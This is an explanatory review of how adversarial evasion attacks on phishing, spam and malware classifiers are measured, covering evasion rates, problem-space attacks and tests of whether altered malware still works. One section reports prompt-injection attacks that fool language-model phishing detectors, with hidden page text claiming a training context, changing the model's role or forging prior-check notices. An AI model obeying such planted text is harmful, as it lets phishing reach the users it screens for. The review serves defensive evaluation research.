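# Human-centred evaluation of adversarial attacks on security classifiers

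## Security classifiers, evasion attacks and the people behind the filter

A security classifier is a machine-learning system that labels files, messages or webpages as malicious or harmless. Mail providers, browser makers and antivirus companies use them to stop malware, spam and phishing before they reach people. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a malicious item until the classifier labels it harmless. Most studies of these attacks count how often the altered items get through. Human-centred studies also measure whether the items that get through still persuade, trick or infect anyone.

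### How a security classifier works

Before a classifier assesses a file or message, software converts it from the form a person sees into a list of numbers, called features. The classifier then combines these into a single score. A malware classifier for PDF documents might count the scripts and other objects inside the file. A spam filter might give each word a weight, so that words common in spam raise the score and words from ordinary correspondence lower it. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a phishing detector that takes its features from a page's HTML code, including its login forms, scripts and footers.

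A decision threshold turns the score into a label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write the score as g(x), where x is the list of features. Their classifier labels an item harmless if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise. Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space, while the real files, messages and pages belong to the problem space. An attacker can edit only the real item, and some changes to the features don't correspond to any possible change in it.

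Yuan and colleagues' detector flagged 98 of every 100 phishing pages (true positives) and missed 2 (false negatives), a true positive rate of 0.98. It also wrongly flagged 4 of every 100 legitimate pages (false positives), a false positive rate of 0.04. These rates are good for a research dataset that is half phishing. But if only one page in a thousand were phishing, the detector would block 980 phishing pages and 39,960 legitimate ones over a million page visits. That is about 41 false alarms for every correct one, too many for practical use.

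Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that companies set their phishing detectors to keep false alarms rare, and so miss more phishing pages. One company missed more than 9,000 in a month. The commercial detector they describe uses two thresholds. It compares a page's appearance with the websites of known brands and computes a confidence that the page is an imitation. It labels high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as benign, and queues those in between for human security operators.

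The opposite choice makes sense when someone will check the alarms. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a language-model-based detector that examines suspicious links from social platforms and messaging. Its designers aimed to miss as little phishing as possible and accepted a manageable number of false positives, because other services can verify the flagged links.

### What an attacker can know and change

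Evasion attacks on classifiers are older than the current wave of AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, trace them in spam filtering to 2004, when two research groups showed how altered messages could get past simple linear filters. The attacker in such a case leaves the training of the classifier alone and changes only the item that the classifier will examine. The result is an adversarial sample. (Some studies, including that of Draganovic and colleagues, use the word more loosely for any real phishing page that got past a detector, whether or not anyone altered it for that purpose.)

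Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the model's design. This is rarely realistic, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit samples and see the resulting labels or scores. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know, for example, which features the classifier uses but not what it learned from them.

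Attackers also differ in what they can change. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker seeks the sample x with the lowest score g(x) while keeping its distance from the original malicious sample below a limit, d_max. The attacker wants a score well below the detection threshold because the defender could catch a borderline sample by adjusting the threshold slightly. The measure of distance depends on the application. In spam, it might be the number of words the spammer can alter without losing the message's meaning. In PDF malware, the attacker can add content to the file but cannot feasibly remove any.

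The distance limit also represents people in the mathematics, but only indirectly. In image classification, where much of the theory developed, researchers keep the change small so that a human viewer does not notice it and still recognises the picture. The viewer's role there is to judge the change, whereas in phishing the person is the target, and the attack fails if they recognise the altered page as phishing. A small distance in feature space does not determine whether they will. For malware, hardly anybody looks at the bytes of a program, and the limit stands in for the program's ability to run, which the attacker has to preserve.

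An attack is usually summarised by its evasion rate, the share of altered malicious samples that the classifier lets through. Interpreting this rate requires a baseline, the share the classifier lets through when the same kind of sample is unaltered. Yuan and colleagues' detector, for example, missed 2% of phishing pages before anyone tried to evade it.

### Two decisions, one by software and one by a person

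Draganovic and colleagues frame a survey of 126 people with a model of phishing defence as a two-step decision. When a user follows a link to a website, a detector analyses the page. If the detector labels it phishing, the user never sees the page and may get a warning instead. Otherwise the browser displays the page, and the user must decide whether to trust it. The attack ends if they recognise the page as phishing, but if they do not, they may hand over a password or a card number.

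The harm from a false negative therefore depends on the user, who may recognise a clumsy imitation of a bank and close the tab, losing a few seconds, or may believe it and lose money, time or private data. Both outcomes count as one error. Suppose one detector misses twenty crude pages, each of which would deceive 5% of the people who see it, and another misses ten excellent copies, each of which would deceive 90%. The second detector has half as many false negatives, but if one person views each missed page, nine people would be deceived on average, compared with one for the first detector.

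Yuan and colleagues argue that a phishing page must get past the detector to succeed, but that this is not enough. They conclude that showing adversarial pages are a problem in reality requires testing both the machine and the human. This seems right for phishing, but evasion rates still matter a great deal when the attacker can try millions of times.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than about any other type of crime it tracks. Across all types, it received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, or an average of $20,699 per complaint. This average is not an estimate of the cost of a missed phishing page, because it covers every kind of internet crime, including investment fraud, and excludes people who closed the page and had nothing to report.

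### What the person has to do

The two-step model fits phishing websites best, because a phishing page achieves nothing until somebody believes it. Even within phishing, the second step can happen away from a webpage, for example in a phone call, where a detector that inspects webpages cannot intervene. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026), 22.3% of the emails offered a route other than a link, either alone or alongside one: a phone number, a reply address, an attachment or a cryptocurrency payment.

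Spam must get someone to read it and then act, but it need not deceive them about who sent it. A person who orders pills from a spam-advertised pharmacy may know what kind of shop it is. The spammer needs a customer, so asking people whether a message looks genuine would miss much of what makes spam succeed.

Malware has to run, and the user's role in this ranges from decisive to none. Some malware is disguised as something useful, and the user has to download and start it. But a "drive-by download" can infect a computer through a software flaw when the user just visits a page. For these attacks, studying whether people find the page convincing does little to predict infection. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that drive-by attacks have become harder to carry out, and connect this with a resurgence of large attacks that manipulate people. The user of an infected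 computer may also not be the main victim. The Storm network, for example, used hijacked computers to send spam to other people.

Sometimes the human behind the filter is a member of staff rather than a customer or victim, such as a security operator who works through the middle band of uncertain pages or a moderator who reviews reported messages on a platform. These workers know that something may be wrong, have tools, and see suspicious items all day. In the company that Draganovic and colleagues describe, the operators' verdicts also feed back into training, so an operator's mistake could affect how the detector labels later pages. Results from ordinary users do not carry over to these workers, or vice versa.

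### The chain from evasion to harm

For any of these threats, one can write the probability that an attempt ends in harm as a product:

P(harm) = P(passes the filter) × P(reaches a person, given that it passed) × P(deceives the person or executes, given that it passed and reached them) × P(causes loss, given all of the above)

The order of the steps can vary. A mail filter acts before the message reaches anyone, whereas a browser checks a page after the user has followed the link. The product is the same as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. This conditioning matters because changes that help a sample past the classifier may also change its effect on people. If an alteration doubles the evasion rate but halves the chance of deceiving the reader, the attacker has gained nothing.

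Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured such a chain in the field. They infiltrated the Storm network and replaced the links in some of its spam with links to harmless imitations of the advertised sites. A pharmacy campaign targeted 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of the messages, 10,522 recipients visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. The other main campaign tried to spread the Storm malware, disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard. It targeted 83.7 million addresses and drew 3,827 visits, and 316 people ran the program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. About one visitor in 12 ran the program, while about one in 376 tried to buy from the pharmacy. No test of a spam filter would have revealed this roughly 30-fold difference.

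Their chain lacks a figure for how many messages got past spam filters overall, because they did not know which filters each provider and user ran. On their own test accounts, Gmail put 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages in the inbox and Hotmail none, while a commercial filter at their department let through 0.131%. They also did not observe losses, because their pharmacy returned an error message at the checkout and they counted the attempt as a sale.

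Oest and colleagues studied later links in the chain, using data from a large financial company whose customers phishers often target. Over one year they recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages. At least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction, a figure that covers deception and loss together. The timing data also show that the first link, whether a page passes the filter, depends partly on when the user clicks. Detection came on average nine hours after the first victim's visit, browser warnings took a further seven hours to reach their peak, and 37.73% of victim traffic arrived after detection.

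Most research covers much less of the chain than these two studies.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Whether a classifier labels altered samples harmless | Passing the filter |
| Execution tests | Whether altered malware still runs and does what the original did | Execution, leaving out whether a person would start it |
| Perception ratings | Whether people notice a change in a text, logo or image | Deception, but only indirectly |
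| Experiments with users | Whether people accept a malicious item as genuine | Deception, under the conditions of the study |
| Observation of deployed systems | Missed items, visits, stolen credentials, fraud | Potentially any link, often several merged into one figure |

A user experiment measures the third factor of the product only if its malicious items would have passed a filter. Draganovic and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of how people judge phishing websites, published between 2006 and 2021, and found none that used pages that had got past a deployed machine-learning detector. Those studies measured how people respond to phishing in general, including phishing that a detector would have blocked before anyone saw it.

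## Automated tests: what an evasion rate measures

Automated tests of a filter involve no people, so researchers can run them on a far larger scale than user studies. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that screen text for harmful or deceptive content, using 64,478 automated verdicts. The evasion rate in such a test depends heavily on choices the researchers make before they alter any samples.

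### A robustness test, step by step

Biggio and colleagues tested detectors of PDF malware in what has become the usual sequence, which begins with training classifiers. They collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained on half, kept the other half for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that label objects inside a PDF. They measured how often each classifier missed malicious files at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones. Without a fixed false-alarm rate, a classifier could look robust by flagging more files.

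Next they specified what the attacker knew and could do. One simulated attacker had the trained classifier. Another knew only the features and the type of algorithm, and had to train a substitute on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled. Both could only add keywords, up to a limit that ranged from 0 to 50.

A search program then changed each malicious sample in small steps, always in the direction that lowered its score fastest, until the budget ran out. The researchers then ran the classifier on the altered samples and counted the misses. At a budget of zero, this count gives the ordinary miss rate. The linear classifier missed almost all the malware after only 5 to 10 additions, and the attacker with the substitute did nearly as well as the one with full knowledge.

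An evasion rate depends on the attacker's budget and knowledge, and means little unless both are reported. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) attacked Android malware detectors by adding up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each app. Among detectors with no mathematical guarantee against such additions, the average evasion rate was 62.3% for an attacker who picked fragments blindly and 96.4% for one who knew the whole model. The rate also depends on how the defender retrains the detector. The strongest attacker got every app past a detector called DRMD, but the rate fell to 26% when the altered apps were included in its monthly retraining.

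### Which samples belong in the denominator

Suppose a test uses N malicious samples, and the classifier detects D of them before anyone alters them. After alteration, it labels P of the N samples harmless, and E of those P are samples it had detected before. Researchers then report one of two rates, often under the same name:

evasion rate over all samples = P / N

evasion rate over detected samples = E / D

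The choice can change the result a great deal. In this invented example, every sample that a detector missed at the start stays missed.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious samples (N) | 100 | 100 |
| Detected before alteration (D) | 95 | 50 |
| Detected before, missed after (E) | 19 | 10 |
| All misses after alteration (P) | 24 | 60 |
| Rate over detected samples (E / D) | 20% | 20% |
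| Rate over all samples (P / N) | 24% | 60% |

The attack makes each detector miss a fifth of the malicious samples it had caught, so both have the same evasion rate over detected samples. But people protected by detector B would face two and a half times as many malicious items as those protected by the other.

Herzog and colleagues calculate the evasion rate as a share of detected samples, because malware the detector already missed is no success for the attacker. They report those misses separately through the F1 score, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed malware and false alarms. This is sound as long as readers look at both numbers. One of their detectors had an evasion rate of 0% but an F1 of only 13.1. The ordinary version of the same detector scored 37.5, and the strongest attacker evaded it every time. Someone choosing by evasion rate alone would pick the first detector,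 even though it is worse at telling malware from harmless software.

The email results of Li and colleagues show the same effect in current systems. JEV, a commercial product that returns probabilities for questions its customer sets in advance, detected 62 of 100 unaltered phishing emails. The most effective alteration got 18 of those 62 (29%) through. If the 38 it originally missed still got through, 56 of 100 would reach the inbox. Three open-weight language models from the GLM family detected 77 to 81 emails and missed 8–11% of those after the same alteration, so roughly 25 to 32 would get through. Most of the difference between JEV and the GLM models was there before the attack.

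### Feature space and problem space

The search program in the PDF test worked on lists of numbers. That is fairly safe for PDF keywords, because an attacker who needs three more of one keyword can insert three more objects. For many other kinds of sample, nobody knows how to build a real object with a given list of features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalised this problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, and later work builds on their treatment.

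They write z for the real object and φ(z) = x for its features. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ harmless. In a problem-space attack, the attacker applies a transformation T to the object itself, and the classifier then sees

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features, which come along with the intended change. To add one function call to an app, for example, an attacker must also supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, and these add features too. The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

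Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realisable attack:

- The attacker must have a way of making the change. Adding code to an app is often possible where removing code would break it.
- The object must keep its function or meaning. For malware, the malicious behaviour must survive, which researchers check by running it.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive routine processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

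Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, but a feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space one. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat feature-space results as a theoretical upper bound. Images are an exception, because an attacker can set each pixel independently and so produce almost any list of features. Problem-space attacks can still be practical. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues built one that transplants code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and it took minutes per app on average.

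Plausibility is the condition that most clearly needs human judgement, and Pierazzi and colleagues say that checking it may require manual analysis. They have in mind an analyst auditing the object, but a phishing victim judges how the page looks. An analyst might find a page's code bizarre while a visitor, who sees only the login form, types in a password. A wrong logo might also make a visitor suspicious of a page whose code looks ordinary to an analyst.

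### Distance as a stand-in for the eye

The distance that stands in for a human viewer in image research is usually an Lp norm, which for a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line distance. Two limiting cases are also common. L0 counts how many pixels changed, and L∞ takes the largest single change. These measures are attractive because a viewer will presumably see the same picture if no pixel changes by more than a few shades, and a computer can enforce that limit without asking anyone.

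Even for images, Lp distance is a poor measure of what people see. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. A slight rotation changes nearly every pixel, so the distance is large, but people barely see a difference. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small.

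*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The study's experiments with human viewers gave evidence against using pixel norms, or any of three more elaborate similarity measures, to define a "small" change.

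Attacks held to the same limit on total change can produce images that look very different. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as a 7, limiting the total change in grey levels to 5,000 units. One version of the attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7, while another produced an obvious blend of the two digits under the same limit.

For programs, web pages and text, there is even less reason to expect distance to track what people notice. An app's features may record which permissions and functions its code mentions. Adding two hundred of them is a large change in feature space, but the person who installs the app sees none of it. A phisher can shift a page's features without changing its display by adding invisible links to the code, or change the page's whole look by swapping a single image file. Adding one "not" to a text can reverse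 its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

A more basic problem is that the norms measure how far a sample has moved from its original, but a phishing victim has never seen the original phishing page. If victims compare the page with anything, they compare it with their memory of the real bank's site. A large change could therefore make the page more convincing by bringing it closer to the genuine site.

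### Cheap and expensive attacks on phishing pages

In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) compared changes to real pages with changes to features, using the same detectors for both. They built 18 phishing detectors from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (the web address, the page's HTML code, or both). They tried 12 attacks and repeated the procedure 50 times with new random splits of the data.

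Four kinds of attacker could each target the address, the HTML or both. The weakest could edit only their own page. They guessed that the detector looked at the length of the address and the balance of internal and external links, changed those, and never learned whether the changes had worked. A better-informed attacker made similar edits knowing how the detector computed these features. The other two could write directly into the detector's internals, one before its validity checks and one after them. The one who wrote after the checks could even give a web address a length of zero.

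Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the loss in detection from the low-effort attacks as 3–10%, but individual detectors varied more widely. On one dataset, when the weakest attacker changed both the address and the HTML, a logistic regression detector that used all the features fell from detecting 86% of the pages to 36%, while detectors using the other two algorithms fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) showed no statistically significant loss (p = 0.22). If the attack had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 22% of the time. Apruzzese and colleagues call such detectors immune, which is too strong a conclusion from a test that failed to find a difference, although 50 repeats would probably have revealed a large effect.

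Some low-effort attacks made phishing pages easier to detect. One detector that used only the web address caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the attacker's guesses had made the pages look more like phishing. An evasion rate calculated only over samples detected before the attack would not show this, since it leaves out pages that the detector caught only after they were altered.

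Write access to the detector made a large difference. On one dataset, the detectors that used only HTML missed every sample when the attacker changed HTML features after the validity checks. They missed far fewer when the attacker had to edit the page or get past those checks. Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless defend feature-space tests against the criticism of Pierazzi and colleagues. They argue that an attacker who can write inside the detector, for example because it runs on a compromised device, doesn't need to build a matching webpage. The argument is valid, but the evasion rate then applies only to attackers with that access. Such an attacker might find it simpler to overwrite the verdict, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider these attacks very unlikely in phishing because they require too many resources.

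The most dramatic result in this line of work comes from *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), which extended the study with 6 new changes to web addresses and 37 to HTML, and let the attacker combine changes to the page with changes to its features. Detection could then fall from 0.95 to 0. That is a worst case in which the attacker can reach the detector's internals, and it shouldn't be read as the expected result of editing a phishing page. The paper also reports that some changes that took little effort had devastating effects, so the original 3–10% is not an upper limit for such attacks.

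### Language models as phishing detectors

Newer detectors give a language model a page's address, code and screenshot and ask whether the page is phishing. This creates a different weakness, because the model may treat text on the page as an instruction. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, in *Clouding the Mirror*. The instructions included claims that the page belonged to a security course, attempts to give the model a different role, and attempts to make it refuse the task or return unusable output.

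The test used 2,000 altered pages, made by placing each of 25 messages in eight locations on imitation login pages for ten brands. It also used 25 real phishing pages, each altered in nine ways. Every model had correctly flagged every unaltered page, so the two denominators give the same rate. The table compares a simple request for a verdict with InjectDefuser, a defence that marks page content as untrusted, looks up the brand's real web domains and checks the format of the answer.

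| Model | Imitation pages, simple request | Imitation pages, with defence | Real pages, simple request | Real pages, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% |

For GPT-5, the defence looks almost perfect on the imitations but clearly weaker on real pages, which is a good reason to distrust rates measured on templates alone. For Gemma, part of the improvement came from flagging more pages in general. With the defence, it wrongly flagged 25.2% of ordinary legitimate websites, up from 6.5%.

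Koide and colleagues count any response other than a valid "phishing" verdict as a success for the attacker, so these percentages include refusals and malformed answers as well as pages labelled harmless. Refusals and malformed answers do break an automated system, but the surrounding software might still block a page when it receives no verdict. The rate therefore measures how often the classifier fails, and only an operator who knows how the software handles a missing verdict could use it to work out how many pages would reach users.

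In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared more recent models on email. Before any attack, detection ranged from 52% for Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety screening, to 81% for the best GLM model. One of the simplest alterations was to add a statement that the email was a training example. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, and the general language models missed between 0% and 28% of theirs. JEV was unaffected. Another alteration combined two forged notices that an earlier check had cleared the email. It got 29% of flagged emails past JEV and 33% past OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

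Li and colleagues also sent unaltered cases again and counted changed verdicts, because language models may give different answers to the same input, a problem that mattered little in older tests. The general language models changed 4.0–8.6% of their verdicts with no attack, whereas JEV and Llama Guard 3 changed none on the phishing task. The GLM models' 8–11% under the forged notices is thus not far above their own noise. JEV's 29% is a real effect of the attack, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on 62 emails (95% confidence interval 18–40%).

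### Invisible to whom?

None of these phishing tests showed users an altered item. Apruzzese and colleagues state that users will not notice the links hidden in a page's code, and add that the changes need not be completely invisible as long as people still fall for the page. Both claims are reasonable for links that the browser never displays, but less so for a shortened web address, which a visitor can see and might find odd.

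Koide and colleagues require the attack's instructions to be inconspicuous to users but readable by the model. Browsers don't display code comments or hidden elements, so a user study of those would add little. Whether users notice tiny or faint text depends on their eyesight and attention, which Koide and colleagues did not test. For instructions in the web address, they cite earlier research that many people don't reliably check the address bar. Instructions in the undisplayed locations also generally had higher success rates, so the assumption that users won't notice the instructions is safest for the most successful attacks.

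The email comparison did not include human readers. If a mail program displayed the sentence calling the message a training example, the recipient would read it too. At least some people would then probably stop treating the message as a real request from their bank. An alteration that gets 62% of flagged emails past the classifier could be close to useless if it also shows recipients that the email is fake.

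If people can't perceive a change, the altered page should deceive them as often as the original, and any increase in pages that pass the filter would then bring a matching increase in victims. A visible change may alter how often the page deceives people, so a higher evasion rate doesn't guarantee more victims.

### What the rate can and cannot establish

A high evasion rate on real, working samples is solid evidence of a weakness in the classifier, because each evading sample is a counterexample that the defender can inspect. Sending the same samples to several classifiers also compares them fairly. But the samples must still be malicious after they are modified. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that correcting a fake "go0gle.com" to the genuine address would not count as evasion, since the result is no longer a phishing address.

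Low rates are harder to interpret. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF test, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers because the search program got stuck in regions where small changes had no effect on the score. When the researchers steered it towards samples resembling harmless files, it evaded the networks far more often. A low rate is easier to interpret when a proof supports it. Herzog and colleagues designed a detector whose malware score cannot fall when an attacker adds features, so its 0% evasion rate holds for every attack that only adds features. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove malicious features, and providing it lowered the detector's F1 score from 48.1 to 38.4.

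An evasion rate does not measure harm. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that even a small loss of detection matters because phishers create thousands of sites every day. This is plausible, but it depends on how many people visit those sites and believe them. For the detectors whose detection rate fell from about 95% to 80%, 20 out of 100 phishing pages would get through instead of 5. With the same number of visitors per page, there would be four times as many victims if the altered pages were as convincing as the originals, and no additional victims if they were a quarter as convincing.

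## Execution tests: does evasive malware still work?

A program can get past a malware classifier because it is broken. Suppose an attacker's tool corrupts some ransomware while rewriting part of it, and a classifier that inspects files without running them labels the result benign. The automated test records a successful evasion, but on the victim's computer the program crashes before it encrypts any documents. The altered file fails at functionality preservation, which means that altered malware still runs and does what the original did. Running the altered program checks for this, much as a test with people checks whether an altered phishing page still deceives its visitors.

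Some large studies omit execution tests. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five automatic generators to produce 77,943 altered Windows files. Of the malware that EMBER, a widely used classifier, had originally detected, 98% evaded it after alteration in one part of the collection and 92% in the other. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked, and they warn that some may be faulty. Their quality checks did find that one generator sometimes returned the same file for several different inputs, which happened 2,143 times in one part of the collection. These outputs were failures because a single file can't preserve the behaviour of several different malicious programs. They replaced these files, but checking for duplicates would not detect a unique file that no longer works.

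### Levels of proof

Researchers can check functionality at several levels, and each level leaves something open.

| What the check establishes | How researchers check it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The file has a valid format | Software inspects its headers, sections and tables | Whether the program starts |
| The app rebuilds and installs | They repackage it and put it on a phone or emulator | Whether it starts, since none of its code has run |
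| The program runs without crashing | They launch it, use it for a while and look for fatal errors | Whether the malicious part still runs |
| Its behaviour matches the original's | They record what both versions do and compare the logs | Whether the recorded actions achieve anything, and what happens outside the test |
| The harmful action takes place | They look for the result, such as encrypted files or a password arriving at a test server | Whether a person would have let the program run |

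Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, tested a defence for Windows malware classifiers and stopped at the first level. They checked each altered file's overall structure, sections, table of imported functions and byte randomness, with pass rates from 87.3% to 96.1%. They report a combined pass rate of 92.4% and an evasion rate of 29.3%. They also report that 27.0% of attacks evaded the defence with functionality preserved, which is the product of those two rates.

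That conclusion is too strong, because they report no test that ran the programs. The combined rate is doubtful even as a measure of file structure. It equals the average of the four separate rates, but the share of files that pass all four checks can't exceed the lowest of those rates, 87.3%. The randomness check is also a poor test of whether a program works, because compressed programs run normally even though their bytes look very random.

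### Smoke tests and runtime tests on Android

For Android apps, the usual minimum is a smoke test, in which researchers rebuild the altered app and may also install it. In a runtime test, they also start the app and observe it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that smoke tests dominated. For two attacks, researchers checked only that the apps could be rebuilt. For most of the others, they also installed apps, often by hand and in small numbers. Researchers who ran the apps mostly looked for crashes or for a particular message in the phone's log. None compared detailed records of what the original and altered apps did. Malicious code often runs in the background without using the screen or writing to the log, so an altered app's menus may still work when its malicious code does not.

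Scano and colleagues used a stricter test. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a physical phone, because many malicious apps detect emulators (software that imitates a phone) and hide their behaviour. One tool explored the app's screens in a fixed order while another recorded its use of security-sensitive functions, such as those for storage and networking. Each pair ran for four minutes. An altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, never ran the decoy code the attack had inserted, and used every monitored function that the original had used.

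DroidBreaker applied this test to its own attack, which has the same name, and to three older ones: Pierazzi and colleagues' code-transplant attack; ADE, which both adds and disguises parts of an app; and AdvDroidZero, which works without knowledge of the detector.

| Attack | Passed the smoke test | Ran without fatal errors | Behaviour matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, full knowledge of the detector | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
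| Code transplant, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Code transplant, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Code transplant, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, no knowledge of the detector | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The ADE result is the clearest warning against relying on smoke tests. Every app passed, but only 16% of those that Scano and colleagues then ran behaved like the originals. They used apps that ADE's developers had released because the attack produced no working files from their own samples.

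The failures of the code transplant are harder to interpret. As published, it built only 4 of 100 apps against one detector and none against another, and none of the four ran. But Scano and colleagues also found that it depended heavily on the versions of several Android development tools, and that two modest repairs made all the apps run. Some of the failure may therefore come from the age of the software. The final number of matching apps is also uncertain, because it is 32 in their table and 38 in their text.

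DroidBreaker's own four failures had little to do with the attack. Two of the apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changing anything. For the other two, the recording tool could not reconstruct everything the app did. Rebuilding an unchanged app is a useful baseline because it separates damage done by the attack from damage done by the tools. The 92% pass rate is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81–98%. It applies to apps that are fairly easy to unpack, because the researchers excluded those with protective packing.

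Even this test checks only that the altered app uses the same functions, not that it still carries out the harmful action. An app that opened a network connection to the wrong address could pass. DroidBreaker could conceivably cause this error because it encrypts web addresses inside the app.

### When the original never behaves the same way twice

Unaltered malware can also behave differently from one run to the next. Its actions may depend on the network, other programs and timing, and some malware is designed to make random choices. A difference in behaviour between the original and the altered version may therefore be due to chance.

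Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, had to deal with this because their attack targets detectors that judge behaviour. Such a detector runs a program in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious software, and classifies the sequence of its API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The attack adds extra calls that should have no effect on what the malware does. Digregorio and colleagues ran each original five times and each altered version five times. If O₁ to O₅ are the sets of calls from the original's runs and A₁ to A₅ those from the altered version's runs, they counted functionality as preserved when

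O₁ ∩ … ∩ O₅ ⊆ A₁ ∪ … ∪ A₅

Every call that the original made in all five runs had to appear in at least one run of the altered version. This condition was met in 89% of cases.

They call 89% a lower bound, since chance could explain some of the mismatches. But chance can also hide real damage. If the original contacts its controller in only four runs out of five, that call drops out of the comparison, and the altered version passes even if it never makes contact. An altered program that crashes in four runs and works in one could also pass. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 89%.

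Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, handled the variation by measuring it. They compared two runs by the distance

d = (edits needed to turn one call sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

A distance of 0 means that two runs produced identical sequences. The MalGuise paper first ran every original program twice and set a limit that 99.5% of these pairs stayed within. An altered program counted as preserved if its distance from the original was below the same limit. MalGuise preserved behaviour in 91.7–93.5% of the evading samples tested, depending on the detector and its threshold, compared with 39.2–50.8% for an older attack. The comparison is convincing because it used the same test for both attacks. The absolute figures are less certain, because a single limit for all programs has to be loose enough for erratic malware, and a program that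 normally behaves steadily could lose some of its functions and still pass.

Ling and colleagues also inspected failures by hand and found two main causes. Some malware keeps extra data beyond the official end of the file, and the alteration disturbed it. Other samples contained junk code that ignores the normal rules for returning from a function. Some kinds of malware were therefore more likely to break than others.

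*DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, with over 95% of the altered Android apps still working. Its attack makes a much lighter change, adding or removing only permissions and intents, which are an app's declarations of what it may access and which requests it responds to. An extra permission should do no damage, but removing one that the malware needs, such as permission to send text messages, could disable it. Doan and colleagues installed the apps in an emulator, sent them random taps with a tool called Monkey, and compared the behaviour logs. Random taps reach only part of an app, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when run in an emulator. So the 95% doesn't show that this attack is less likely to break the malware than DroidBreaker, which scored 92% on a stricter test.

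### Combining evasion and functionality

Suppose 80% of altered samples evade a detector and 89% still work. If the two properties are independent, meaning that working samples evade as often as broken ones, the usable share is

0.80 × 0.89 = 0.712

or about 71 out of 100 samples. This is the malware equivalent of a joint success rate, except that no person has made a decision yet.

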